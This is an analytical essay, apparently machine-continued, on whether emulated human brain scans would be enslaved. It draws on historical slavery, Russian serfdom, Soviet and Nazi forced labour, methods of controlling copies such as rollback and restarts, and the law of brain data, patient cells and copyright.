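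The task matters so much because mistakes do more damage in some kinds of work than in others. To use invented numbers, suppose a free worker finishes 100 pieces of work a month and spoils 2 of them, while the same worker under threat of a whipping finishes 130 and spoils 13. If a spoiled piece is just wasted, like a dropped handful of cotton, the owner gets 117 good pieces instead of 98. But a faulty contract can cost far more than the fee for drafting it. If each spoiled piece does as much damage as five good ones are worth, the free worker's output is worth 88 good pieces and the threatened worker's only 52. At these error rates, threats leave the owner worse off once a mistake does more damage than about 1.7 good pieces are worth.

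The model is based on the idea that fear and anger raise arousal, which helps with physical work but can spoil mental work. Fenoaltea cites a claim that only 20 to 25 per cent of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. That figure appears to come from the American officer S. L. A. Marshall, whose methods later historians have strongly criticised, so it is poor evidence for the idea, though the idea itself is reasonable.

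The historical examples are better. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, but the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Slaves in the gold mines of the Colombian Chocó won their freedom unusually often, which fits the same pattern because they separated gold from loose gravel, a job that needs more care than strength. Even galley rowing, one of Hanson's examples of work suited to full control, is a mixed case, because the technically better way of rowing required skilled oarsmen.

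Careless workers could also ruin property. A Roman slave could tend about five iugera of vines (a little over a hectare), which cost about five times his price to establish. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with only about $200 of property that carelessness or malice could easily damage, roughly a quarter of an average slave's price. So a cotton planter could tolerate sullen workers more easily than a vineyard owner could.

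Fenoaltea classifies the jobs himself, which weakens this evidence. Someone who knows that the Chocó miners often went free has a motive to classify their work as delicate. A stronger test would be to rate the jobs before looking at how owners treated the workers.

### Why owners let slaves buy their freedom

The economist Yoram Barzel argued in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) that owners sold slaves their freedom because policing them was costly. Policing includes finding out what a slave can do as well as making her do it. If policing cost nothing, the owner would take everything a slave could produce above her keep. To buy herself, she would have to borrow the value of all that output, and she would spend the rest of her life working just as hard to repay the loan. But some skilled slaves in the South paid for their freedom within ten years, so they must have been able to earn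 much more for themselves than their owners had been getting out of them.

Barzel takes an example from the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who travelled through the South in the 1850s. An executor managed an estate that included a clever enslaved man who should have earned it $150 a year. One year the man brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor gave up and offered him his freedom for about $400. The man took extra work in a tobacco factory, got some help from his free brother, and soon paid the whole sum.

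He may have been unproductive partly to bring his price down. Barzel notes that this tactic gave owners a reason to announce that they would never sell. An archdeacon in Barbados opposed self-purchase on the grounds that slaves would misbehave to lower their price. In *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission* (1975), the economist Ronald Findlay had modelled the owner as choosing between paying for supervision and paying the slave, who would work harder if she could save towards her freedom.

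Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, an economist of law, argues in *Slavery and Information* (2013) that slaves were more likely to be freed if they knew things about their work that their owners couldn't easily check. An owner can weigh a basket of cotton, but he can't easily tell whether an enslaved doctor or business agent did as well as anyone could have. If he punishes every bad result, he will often punish good work, so he does better to reward success, for example with freedom. Caplan explains the milder treatment of artisans in much the same way.

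Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci both predict rewards for skilled slaves, but their reasons have different implications for emulations. In Dari-Mattiacci's account, owners used rewards because they didn't know what a slave could do, so an owner who could test many copies of the lawyer might go back to punishment. In Fenoaltea's account, fear itself makes careful work worse, so knowing her ability perfectly wouldn't make punishment more effective.

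Skilled work can also make ownership more attractive. In *Slavery versus Labor*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira (2021) point out that an owner can punish slaves physically, which is most useful in simple jobs where effort is easy to see, and can stop them from leaving, which is most useful in complex jobs where a departing worker takes expensive training with her. They conclude that free workers have the advantage in jobs of middling complexity. But an employer with the right to start another trained copy would lose little when one left, so this reason for owning skilled workers would be weaker for emulations.

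In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Cole studied manumission in Louisiana using databases of more than 100,000 slave sales and other transactions and about 4,060 manumissions, almost all before 1820. Owners may have freed slaves for "good service" in as many as half of the cases in which nobody paid. Family ties were another common motive, since many of the people freed were probably their owners' children. Slaves who bought their own freedom paid about 19 per cent more than the market price, so owners who sold freedom rarely did so out of charity.

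The records are much weaker on skill. Only 1.75 per cent of the manumission documents mention one. Artisans make up 24 per cent of the freed people whose skills are listed, compared with 17 per cent in the general slave records, but that 24 per cent is only about 17 people. Law seems to have mattered more than the type of work. Under Spanish rule, a slave could sue to buy her freedom at a price set by assessors. After 1803, American officials abolished this right, and manumissions fell by about two-thirds relative to slave sales.

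This helps to answer Kassel. A promise of freedom motivates a slave only if she believes it, and an owner who can break his promises has fewer rewards to offer than an employer whom workers can sue. Some societies found ways to make the promise believable. Maryland had a special court for disputes over agreements to free a slave after a certain number of years. Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman owners freed slaves often enough to give them a reason to cooperate. An emulation who could sue her owner over a broken promise would already have one of the legal rights of free workers.

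### What made cotton pickers faster

The most detailed figures on coerced work come from cotton. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, collected the records of 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily entries for about 6,200 enslaved people. Between 1801 and 1862, the amount an average person picked in a day rose about fourfold, or 2.3 per cent a year, without harvesting machines.

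Olmstead and Rhode credit most of the rise to new varieties of cotton, many of them bred from Mexican plants. Larger bolls and sometimes taller plants made the cotton easier to pick, according to Murray (2015), a set of reviews of Edward Baptist's *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014). Baptist, a historian, attributes the rise mainly to torture. He told HistoryNet that overseers weighed each person's cotton, whipped those who fell short of their quota, and often raised the quota for those who met it. To avoid the whip, people had to study their own movements and invent faster ways of picking, such as using both hands equally well.

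That last claim makes the dispute relevant to skilled work. Everyone in this debate accepts that pain can make people pick faster, and Hanson thinks it probably did so on plantations. But he expects threats to discourage inventiveness, so if fear also made pickers more inventive, it had the opposite of the effect he expects.

Sea Island cotton, a long-fibred kind from the Atlantic coast, provides a rough test of whether growing brutality made pickers faster. Planters bred the common Upland cotton for easy picking but did not do the same with Sea Island. A news report, *There's a bitter new battle over whether slave torture was the foundation of the American economy* (2016), explains that over the same 60 years the picking rate for Upland cotton more than tripled while the rate for Sea Island cotton hardly changed. If brutality had caused the increase, Sea Island pickers should have sped up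 too. The test is only rough because coastal planters often set a fixed daily task and let people stop when they had finished it, so punishment there may have changed differently over time.

Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, accepts that better seed was probably part of the cause but calls torture the ultimate one, relying on what survivors of slavery reported. Their testimony is strong evidence that owners enforced quotas with torture, but weaker evidence about what caused the rise in picking over sixty years, because someone in the field couldn't easily separate the effect of the whip from that of better seed. Olmstead and Rhode explain the increase better. Their figures don't show how much people would have picked without the whip, though, since owners could have used it to keep the pace high throughout.

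Comparisons between slave and free farms have a different problem, which is that they measure the work best suited to coercion. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that Southern slave farms produced 28 per cent more than free Southern farms from the same land, labour and capital. Other economists have disputed the figure. Barzel accepts the general finding but thinks the gain came from a pace of work that free people refused. One owner told Olmsted that white men "wouldn't stand it", and the South had no large farms that ran on free wage labour. Barzel adds that slavery lasted only in the activities where it was more productive, so the results from surviving plantations are no reason to expect the same gain in skilled work such as law.

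### Russian farms after serfdom

The end of Russian serfdom allows a better comparison, because millions of people kept farming the same regions after the law changed. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared provinces before and after 1861. Provinces where most farm workers were serfs had lagged behind those that mainly used free labour, and they partly caught up after emancipation.

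The study compares the change in productivity in provinces with many serfs to the change in provinces with few. This removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces, such as soil, and of anything that affected the whole country at once. The study also separates the end of serfdom from the accompanying land reform, which put land under the control of village communes. Productivity grew more slowly in communes that periodically redistributed their land, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have understated the gain from freedom. An earlier version of the study estimates that Russia would have been about 50 per cent richer in 1913 if the serfs had been freed in 1820. That figure projects the measured effect over most of a century, so it is much less certain than the finding that output rose.

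This is the best-designed evidence against coercion, and it comes from ordinary farm work, where Hanson might have expected coercion to work fairly well. If the main cause was the end of the ratchet effect, serfs had been hiding what they could do to avoid higher demands. That would fit Dari-Mattiacci's explanation better than Fenoaltea's. It would also be hard to reconcile with Baptist's account, in which owners kept raising quotas and people kept picking faster, though weighing each person's cotton every day may have made it harder for pickers to hide their ability than it was for serfs.

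### Stalin's scientists and engineers

Caplan's own example is closer to the work emulations would do. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, was in charge of the project, and the scientists had good reason to fear what would happen to them if it failed.

But they had other reasons to work hard. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes scientists who believed their country needed the bomb to defend itself. In January 1946, Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that the state could afford to let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. Spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it, so the project's speed wasn't due to the scientists' effort alone.

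At least one leading physicist managed to leave the Soviet project. Pyotr Kapitsa quarrelled with Beria and asked Stalin in 1945 to release him. He lost his institute and spent years in isolation at his country house, but he survived. The American project had finished first with scientists who could resign, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. The Soviet case shows that people can do brilliant work while afraid for their lives, but it can't show that fear made the work brilliant.

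Soviet prison laboratories come closer to slavery. The police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and later put him in charge of a design office staffed by prisoners, where he developed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined him there after time in the Kolyma gold-mining camps. Prisoners in these offices ate far better than those in ordinary camps and worked with colleagues they respected. They could hope for release if a design succeeded and fear a return to the camps. The authorities freed Tupolev in 1941. He had been one of the country's best designers before his arrest, so the Tu-2 doesn't show whether prison made him better or worse at his job.

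Even for mining and construction, camp managers came to rely on rewards. In *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, Leonid Borodkin and Simon Ertz describe how the Arctic camp at Norilsk rewarded prisoners with better food, shorter sentences and eventually wages. Norilsk existed to produce nickel and other metals, so Caplan's point that the camps didn't care much about output doesn't explain why its managers found terror insufficient.

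### Forced labour in Nazi Germany

German firms used millions of foreign workers and prisoners during the Second World War, mostly for manual and factory work. At the Mittelbau-Dora camp, prisoners assembled V-2 rockets in underground tunnels, and the SS hanged people it suspected of sabotage. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camp and its subcamps, and perhaps 20,000 died. The engineers who had designed the rocket were free and well treated, while captives did the heavy and repetitive work, much as at Potosí.

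A workshop at the Sachsenhausen camp is a better example for Caplan. The SS made about 140 Jewish prisoners forge British banknotes there. The work took great care, and the forgeries were good enough to fool banks. The prisoners expected the guards to kill them when the work was done, but they also had proper beds, better food and cigarettes, which few others in the camp had.

When the SS ordered forged dollars as well, one of the specialists deliberately delayed the work for months, according to survivors. The guards could have killed him at any time, but they couldn't tell a real technical problem from an invented one. If they could have run a copy of him made before he decided to stall, they might have discovered that the delay was deliberate.

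### What carries over to an emulated lawyer

None of these cases compares the same skilled people doing the same work with and without a threat of pain. The Soviet designers were unusually talented before their arrest, and the banknote forgers received privileges as well as threats. An owner of emulations could make this comparison by starting two copies of the lawyer and threatening only one. Where the law allowed it, owners would probably learn within days whether Caplan was right, but the copies would suffer terribly.

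So far, history supports a narrower claim than either man's. Skilled captives can do excellent work under threat of death, so Hanson is wrong if he means that threats are useless outside routine labour. But Tupolev's engineers, the Sachsenhausen forgers and the bomb scientists all had something to gain by working well, so they are poor evidence that terror alone produces good work.

They are not evidence for freedom either, because a prison laboratory with good food fits what Hanson calls mixed control, and its inmates were still prisoners. To get from "pain works badly" to "most emulations will be free", Hanson also needs his claim that being owned weakens motivation even when the owner is generous. The Louisiana and Maryland records suggest why it might, since slaves needed courts to enforce an owner's promises. An owner of emulations could offer a very cheap reward, such as a slow retirement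 that costs $20 a year in the lawyer's case. But a copy who had no contact with retired copies couldn't check whether any had received it.

Fenoaltea's argument about care should carry over fairly well, because a faithful emulation would react to fear as the original person did. The argument would fail if engineers found a way to alter the emulation so that she stayed afraid without losing concentration. Her job also gives her more chances to do damage than a cotton picker had. She could leave a flaw in a contract that nobody would notice for ten years, and if a million copies shared her resentment, many of them might have the same idea.

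An owner could check the work. In the earlier example, suppose other copies read every contract and catch nine out of ten faults before they do any damage. The threatened lawyer's output would then be worth about 110 instead of 52, compared with 97 for a free lawyer whose work gets the same checks. The threatened lawyer produces more contracts, so checking her work costs more, but her output minus that cost would still be worth more than the free lawyer's if each check cost less than 45 per cent of a contract's value. However, reading contracts for faults is itself careful work, and frightened copies might do it badly or cover for one another, so the owner might have to hire free lawyers to check the enslaved ones.

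## Rollback, restarts and memory editing as means of control

An owner could stop the lawyer's reviewers from covering for her by never letting them get to know him. He could start each reviewer from the same state, saved on a good morning before she had any reason to resent him, give her one contract to check, and delete her an hour later. Slaveholders could do nothing like this, because a slave remembered being whipped, and so did everyone who had watched.

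### Erasing a refusal

Suppose the lawyer finds out on Thursday that she has been drafting contracts for a client she despises, and she stops work. Her owner can restore the state he saved on Wednesday night, which is called a rollback. She will be back at her desk with no memory of the discovery or her refusal. He loses Thursday's drafting, and this time he has to hide the client's identity from her, because she would probably refuse again if she found out.

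Rollback would also make it hard for emulated minds to organise. Slaves who planned an escape needed time to find out whom they could trust. An owner who restored every emulation to an earlier state each Sunday night would erase whatever they had learned about one another that week. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, describes software that could reset a whole community to an earlier state if its rulers or its religion changed.

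A rollback erases every memory formed since the last save. Erasing only one memory would require knowing how the brain stored it, and Hanson assumes that the people who run emulations won't understand brains that well. But an owner could often get the same result by choosing which saved state to start emulations from and what to tell them when they woke.

### Trying until something works

If the lawyer turns down a request, her owner can restart her from the moment before he made it and ask differently, perhaps by flattering her or inventing a client with a sick child. If each appeal has a 1 per cent chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300). At ten minutes each, the appeals take 50 hours of running time, which costs about $114 at her usual $20,000 a year. He could run all the copies at once, so he might have his answer in ten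 minutes. He would then save the copy who agreed and make all his workers from her.

This calculation assumes that every appeal has some chance of success. A lawyer who would refuse whatever anyone said could not be persuaded, but she could still be subjected to the repeated drugs or torture that Hanson foresaw in 1994. Hanson suspected that nobody would need those methods, because human values are varied and flexible enough to meet the demand without them. That would protect the lawyer only if someone equally good was willing to take her place.

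Restarts would also let an owner test loyalty. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly. An owner could offer a hundred copies of the lawyer a chance to escape that each believed was real, and count how many took it. He would then delete all hundred and decide whether to use the saved state they came from. Workers started from that state would know nothing about the test.

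Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. He thinks an emulation in an unusual situation will therefore suspect a simulation and be especially loyal. For the same reason, an enslaved lawyer who found a real way to escape might not take it.

Shulman also explains how saved states could increase output. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired or bored they are. An owner could save the lawyer regularly and start each short job with a copy from when she was at her best. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, one copy could read the client's file, and the owner could then save her and divide the drafting among copies who had all just read it. The owner could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best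 as the template for the next generation.

Shulman describes emulations who accept deletion because they share the aims of their group, which he calls a superorganism. He expects emulations who care about their own survival to prefer escape. But an owner who ran them on a machine with no outside connection wouldn't need their consent to delete them, and a copy who lasts forty minutes has little time to act.

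An owner could threaten more suffering than a human could live through. In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Roache discussed how technology might make prison sentences more severe. She noted that a mind running a million times faster than normal could serve 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. She has since said that she doesn't advocate this.

Running a mind faster would save time but not much money, if Hanson is right that hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. A thousand subjective years would cost the lawyer's owner $20 million at any speed, so bluffing would be cheaper if he only wanted obedient workers.

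### A fictional workforce

qntm's 2021 short story "Lena" imagines many of these methods as ordinary business practice. It is written as an encyclopedia entry about MMAcevedo, a scan of a man named Acevedo that companies run for jobs such as driving and warehouse work. Operators follow standard procedures to get each new copy to cooperate. They give him a suitable "current date" and avoid telling him that the original Acevedo is dead, because copies who learn this become withdrawn and reluctant to work. The copies eventually revolt, much sooner than scans made specially for such work, which remain "relatively docile for thousands of hours". The original Acevedo came to regret the scan and wanted every copy deleted.

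The story is not evidence that these methods would work. TophWells, a commenter on *Lena by qntm (2021)*, pointed out that the operators repeat their persuasion every time they start a copy, when they could do it once and save the result. TophWells didn't consider this a flaw, because qntm had said in a later post that the story isn't about uploading, and TophWells read it as a parable about slavery and labour rights. But a real owner would presumably save the persuaded copy, so each new worker would start out willing.

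### Setting a quota

Caplan expects owners to find the right quota by testing copies. His example on Econlib is an extreme case, a quota at the 90th percentile, which nine-tenths of a mixed workforce must fail. An owner who lowered the quota to the 10th percentile would punish only 10 per cent of willing workers, but most of the others could meet it without trying very hard.

Copies of one lawyer all have the same ability, so the owner doesn't face this choice in the same form. Suppose a copy drafts 100 pages a day on average when she does her best, and the owner sets her quota at 95. Her output still varies from day to day. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 pages, she will miss the quota through bad luck alone on about 0.6 per cent of days. If the standard deviation is 10 pages, she will miss it on about 31 per cent of days.

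| Standard deviation of daily output | Days she misses a quota of 95 despite doing her best | Quota she would miss on only 0.6 per cent of days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pages | 0.6 per cent | 95 |
| 5 pages | 16 per cent | 87.5 |
| 10 pages | 31 per cent | 75 |
| 20 pages | 40 per cent | 50 |

The last column shows how much less work an owner would have to accept to avoid punishing honest effort. With a standard deviation of 10 pages, the owner would have to accept 75 pages from a woman who could average 100.

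Unpredictable output also weakens the threat. Suppose the lawyer slacks off and averages 95 pages a day instead of 100. She will then miss a quota of 95 half the time, whatever the standard deviation. In predictable work, slacking raises her daily risk of punishment from 0.6 to 50 per cent, so she has a strong reason not to slack. Where the standard deviation is 10 pages, the risk rises only from 31 to 50 per cent, and she might decide that the extra rest is worth it.

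Even in the predictable job, a lawyer who worked 250 days a year would be punished by mistake once or twice a year, and a million copies would together receive about 6,200 mistaken punishments every working day. An owner who cared only about output might accept this, but each mistaken punishment would give a copy a grievance that the owner might then have to erase.

He could reduce the errors by judging her on a whole month's work. Good and bad days partly cancel out, and if each day's output is independent of the others, a daily standard deviation of 10 pages falls to 2 pages for the average over 25 working days. But he would then have to let the same copy live through the month and remember it. If he started a fresh copy each morning, he could judge each copy on only one day's work.

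Caplan's argument works well for some jobs and badly for others. Testing a few dozen copies would measure the lawyer's average to within a couple of pages even when the standard deviation is 10, so her ability is easy to measure. Some of the remaining variation comes from her, and starting every copy at her best moment would reduce it. The rest comes from the work, since one contract takes an hour and a similar-looking one takes six because the client's earlier agreements contradict each other.

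Peter McCluskey objected in a comment on Caplan's post that owners would have excellent information only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed that way for a long time as the workers experienced it. An owner could have a test copy draft an unusual contract to find out how long it should take, but he would then already have the contract. Testing would be worthwhile only for kinds of task that recurred often. Those are also the tasks that owners could most easily automate, although Caplan's owner might still find plenty of them in a large economy.

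The test copies might also hold back to protect later copies. Because they start from the same state, they could all decide to work at four-fifths of their best speed without communicating. Caplan would prevent this with life-or-death incentives, and an owner could hide the purpose of the test.

### What resets and edits cost

A worker who forgets every day can't get better at her job, and Hanson notes that copies who end after a day's work also give up the chance to learn from it. Her saved state would also go out of date. A lawyer who always woke on the same morning in March wouldn't know about a law passed in April unless someone told her, and each copy would have to spend part of her short life catching up. If she rebels six weeks into a lawsuit, rolling her back to the start wastes about $2,300 in running costs alone, and the court may not wait for her to redo the work.

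In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that a workforce made entirely of short-lived copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. Workers adapt to their jobs. If one copy of a lawyer spent ten years on patents and another spent ten years on leases, there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind. An owner could use a single generalist, who would be worse at both jobs, or keep two templates. He would then have to test both templates for loyalty and ability, and retest either one whenever he let it learn more.

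Hanson also doubts that owners could make minds much more loyal without reducing their mental agility, since genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. If he is right, the copy who took the 300th appeal to heart might be a slightly worse lawyer than the copies who refused. He doesn't estimate the size of the difference, but an owner could measure it by giving them all the same contracts.

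Direct edits are riskier. Shulman expects that most attempts to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes would leave emulations mentally ill or impaired, and that a few might make them more productive. Experimenters would have to delete the failures to free up computers for the next attempt. These failures would harm the people experimented on much more than the owner, who would need to find only one edit that worked and could then copy it for almost nothing.

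How long the limit lasted would depend on how well people understood the brain. In his review of Hanson's book, McCluskey wrote that one of the assumptions he found most uncertain was that human-level intelligence would stay hard to understand. If that assumption is wrong, owners might learn to remove a memory or a mood precisely, and would then need rollback less.

### Who would watch the workers

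Someone has to notice that the lawyer has stopped work and decide which state to restore. McCluskey's objection that fast workers would live through years between a human owner's daily checks applies here. For top managers, who would run faster still, he put the gap at something more like millennia. He thought a company under close human control would change too slowly to compete with one that gave its managers more freedom.

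Resets partly answer this objection. A human owner wouldn't have to watch workers who lasted a day, as long as he had chosen the template carefully and a simple program deleted each copy on schedule. The lawyer can't spend three years planning an escape if each copy of her is deleted after a day. The objection is much stronger for work that depends on a long memory, such as running a firm or handling a complicated lawsuit, because the owner has to leave the worker unsupervised for years of subjective time.

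He could appoint emulated overseers who ran as fast as the workers, but they would have their own interests. Hanson notes in his Overcoming Bias post on slavery that distant owners tended to reward local managers for immediate production, which encouraged the managers to work slaves to death and led to more revolts. An emulated overseer with a quota to fill might likewise run the lawyer until she broke down and hide how often he had restored her.

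McCluskey expects overseers to err in the other direction. He thinks emulated managers would sympathise with emulated workers for the same reason that human managers sympathise with human ones. An owner might look for an emulated overseer who believed that emulations feel nothing that matters morally, but McCluskey asks why such an overseer would care about his own future. If he didn't, threats or rewards would hardly motivate him. But people aren't always so consistent, and many human overseers who feared pain themselves inflicted it on others every day.

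An owner could use the same tools on the overseers. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its police and bureaucracy with copies of one trusted saved state and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its views had time to change. But an overseer who was reset every morning would not remember which workers had lied to him last week, so he would have to rely on written records. If the lawyer or another worker kept those records, he would be trusting the people he was supposed to watch.

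### Using the same tools on oneself

An emulated lawyer who owned herself might choose to use many of these methods. She could start her working copies from a state saved on her best morning, or have a copy read a distressing case file and keep only the written summary. She could save her state before a difficult conversation and return to it if the conversation went badly, though the other person would still remember what was said.

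Shulman describes a woman who cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into two. She cares about both copies equally, but after the split each would care only about herself. Before the split, she would therefore want to edit their loyalties so that they cared about each other.

Hanson thinks such a lineage could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property and contracts, without remaking anyone's values. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including what the copy would start with and that it would end when it could no longer pay. In his 1994 essay, he compared losing a copy this way to being too drunk at a party to remember it.

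Not everyone would accept the comparison. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that deleting a worker is a different case, because the copy in the survey continues from the person who stepped into the machine. When a lawyer is deleted at five o'clock, no one continues from her afternoon, since the other copies share only her morning.

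A self-owning lawyer who deletes her copies resembles an owner in that one person decides on the deletion and a slightly different person undergoes it. The clearest difference is that before each split she can expect to live through the deleted afternoon herself, so she has a reason to keep the work bearable that an owner lacks. In a competitive market she may have little choice about the method, but she can still decide which jobs are too unpleasant to give to a copy.

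This protection depends on her knowing what happens to the copies. If she rolls herself back whenever a day goes badly, she will remember only good days and may keep agreeing to work she has repeatedly begged to stop. An owner would have a strong incentive to hide this from her. A free lawyer could let each copy leave a message before it ended and have someone else store the messages so that she couldn't erase them in the next rollback.

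## Who owns a brain scan and who may run it

Anyone who can load the lawyer's saved state can restart her, roll her back or put her to work, whether or not he has the right to. A court would have to separate the questions of who owns the drive that holds the scan, who controls the data on it, who may start a copy, and whether the running copy is a person who owns herself.

The questions of who owns a brain scan and who may run it could have different answers. Suppose a hospital scans a lawyer's brain after her death and keeps the scan on a drive it rents from a data centre. The data centre owns the drive, but the hospital controls the data under an agreement that lets it study her neurons. Her will forbids anyone to run the scan. A technician runs it anyway, and she wakes up and asks to see a judge. The judge can use property law to determine who owns the drive, but that hardly helps him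 decide what to do about her.

No judge has had to decide who owns a brain scan that can be run as an emulated mind, or who may run it. Lawyers would have to argue from rules that courts and legislatures made for tumours, paintings, cloned sheep and killer whales.

### Cells taken from patients

In 1976 David Golde, a doctor at the University of California, told his patient John Moore that he needed his spleen removed to slow his leukaemia. By Moore's account, Golde had already arranged to keep part of the spleen for research and didn't tell him. Golde grew a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, the university patented it, and two companies agreed to pay at least $440,000 for access. Moore sued, claiming that he still owned the cells and so had a share in whatever came from them.

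In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California rejected this property claim. But it allowed Moore to sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interest in the cells when getting Moore's consent.

Under this approach, the lawyer could sue a doctor who scanned her brain without telling her that he planned to sell copies. She or her estate would have a much weaker case against a firm that later bought the scan, because only her doctor owed her that disclosure. The judges limited liability deliberately, because a property claim would have exposed everyone who handled the cells to liability, including researchers who did not know anything was wrong.

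Some of the judges' reasoning would help the lawyer. Moore had argued that if people have rights over their names and faces, they must have rights over their genetic material. The judges answered that this material was the same in everyone, "no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in the spine". A firm would want the lawyer's scan because it differs from everyone else's. But the judges also held that the patented cell line was legally distinct from Moore's cells, since it took skill to produce. A firm that had spent years turning images of her brain into a working model would argue that the model was legally distinct from her brain for the same reason.

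Justice Mosk, who dissented, thought the right to sue over consent was nearly worthless. Moore would have to prove that no reasonable person in his position would have agreed to the operation if Golde had told the truth, which would be hard because Moore needed the operation. The lawyer might find this easier to prove, since many reasonable people would refuse a scan if they knew their copies would work unpaid. Mosk also objected that the right let a patient refuse consent but not give it in return for a share of the profits.

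A person can consent to a brain scan without consenting to have it run. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if it became easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains. He advised them to grant explicit permission to become uploads. A careful patient would also specify how many copies anyone could run and for what purposes.

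The estate of Henrietta Lacks has tried a different legal argument. In 1951 surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital took tissue from her cervix without her knowledge, and her cells became the first human cells to reproduce indefinitely in a laboratory. The estate is suing companies that use the cells, claiming unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep without paying. In *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss one of these suits. The judge held that the estate didn't have to show that Ultragenyx had committed a separate wrong, only that it had knowingly kept such a benefit.

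That case is still active, according to the estate's lawyers, Seeger Weiss, in *Henrietta Lacks*. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March, as Brittain (2026) reports in *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research*. The terms are confidential. The companies paid or promised something, but no court ruled that they had to, and a settlement sets no precedent.

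A claim like this could succeed against a firm that bought the lawyer's scan knowing that someone had taken it without permission. But the money would go to her estate. The Lacks estate has also asked for a constructive trust, under which Ultragenyx would hold the cells for the estate's benefit. If a court imposed such a trust on running copies of the lawyer, her heirs would in effect own them. Stronger property rights in scans would protect people from hospitals and employers, but property can also be inherited, sold and seized for debt.

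### Brain data and likenesses

Privacy law might give the person scanned control of the data without treating it as property. Colorado and California added "neural data" to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026.

California's law covers information from measuring the activity of someone's nervous system, so it would probably protect recordings of the lawyer's living brain. It may not protect images of the slices cut from her brain after death, because they show structure rather than activity and because a dead woman may not count as a consumer. Colorado has a wider category that includes the body's composition, but only where someone uses the data to identify a person or intends to, and an employer who wants contracts drafted isn't trying to identify anyone.

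Where privacy laws do apply, they typically let people find out what data a company holds on them and ask it to delete that data. If scanning left the original person alive, the human lawyer might demand that a firm delete her brain data while a copy was running on it. If the law recognised only the human as a person, she could use her right to privacy to have the copy killed.

Privacy rights can be harder to lose through terms of service than contractual rights. In March 2026 a federal judge let a customer of the DNA-testing company Nebula Genomics sue under an Illinois genetic privacy law, although Nebula's terms of service had a clause specifying Massachusetts law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics User Can Proceed With Genetic Privacy Lawsuit* (2026), he held that the clause governed only the contract.

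Laws on digital replicas come closer to regulating copied workers. A California law passed in 2024 lets a performer escape a contract clause that allows a replica to do work she would otherwise have done in person. She can do so only if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica, and she had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent her. An emulated worker might want this kind of protection. But the law defines a replica by its realistic voice or appearance, as do most such laws, including Tennessee's 2024 law against imitating people's voices. An emulated lawyer who only drafted documents, without a voice or appearance, would probably fall outside such definitions.

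### Copyright and patents

Copyright law would matter most to emulations who wrote or designed things. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a program called the Creativity Machine. The judges held that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, as Emory Law's *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter* reports.

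The judges based this on the Copyright Act, which describes authors as having lifespans, heirs, nationalities, signatures and intentions. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," they wrote. The emulated lawyer would act as though she had intentions, and she could sign her name. She could also cite the judges' example of married women in the nineteenth century, whom the law recognised as authors even though they could not own their copyrights. But the judges required an author to be human, and left the question of creative machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, to Congress.

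If an emulation isn't human, its owner doesn't automatically get the copyright in what it writes. Stephen Thaler, who built the Creativity Machine, argued that he owned the copyright in a picture it made because the machine was his employee. He lost because a work needs a human author before an employer can claim the copyright. Anyone could therefore copy a novel that an enslaved emulation had written alone, which would make owning novelists less profitable. This would matter little to the owner of an emulated contract lawyer, because clients pay for advice and drafting rather than for copyright.

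The scan itself probably wouldn't qualify for copyright either, since a faithful record of a brain leaves little room for creative choices. The program that turns the scan into a running mind would qualify, like other software, so the lawyer might have full control of her data and still need a licence from a software company before she could run.

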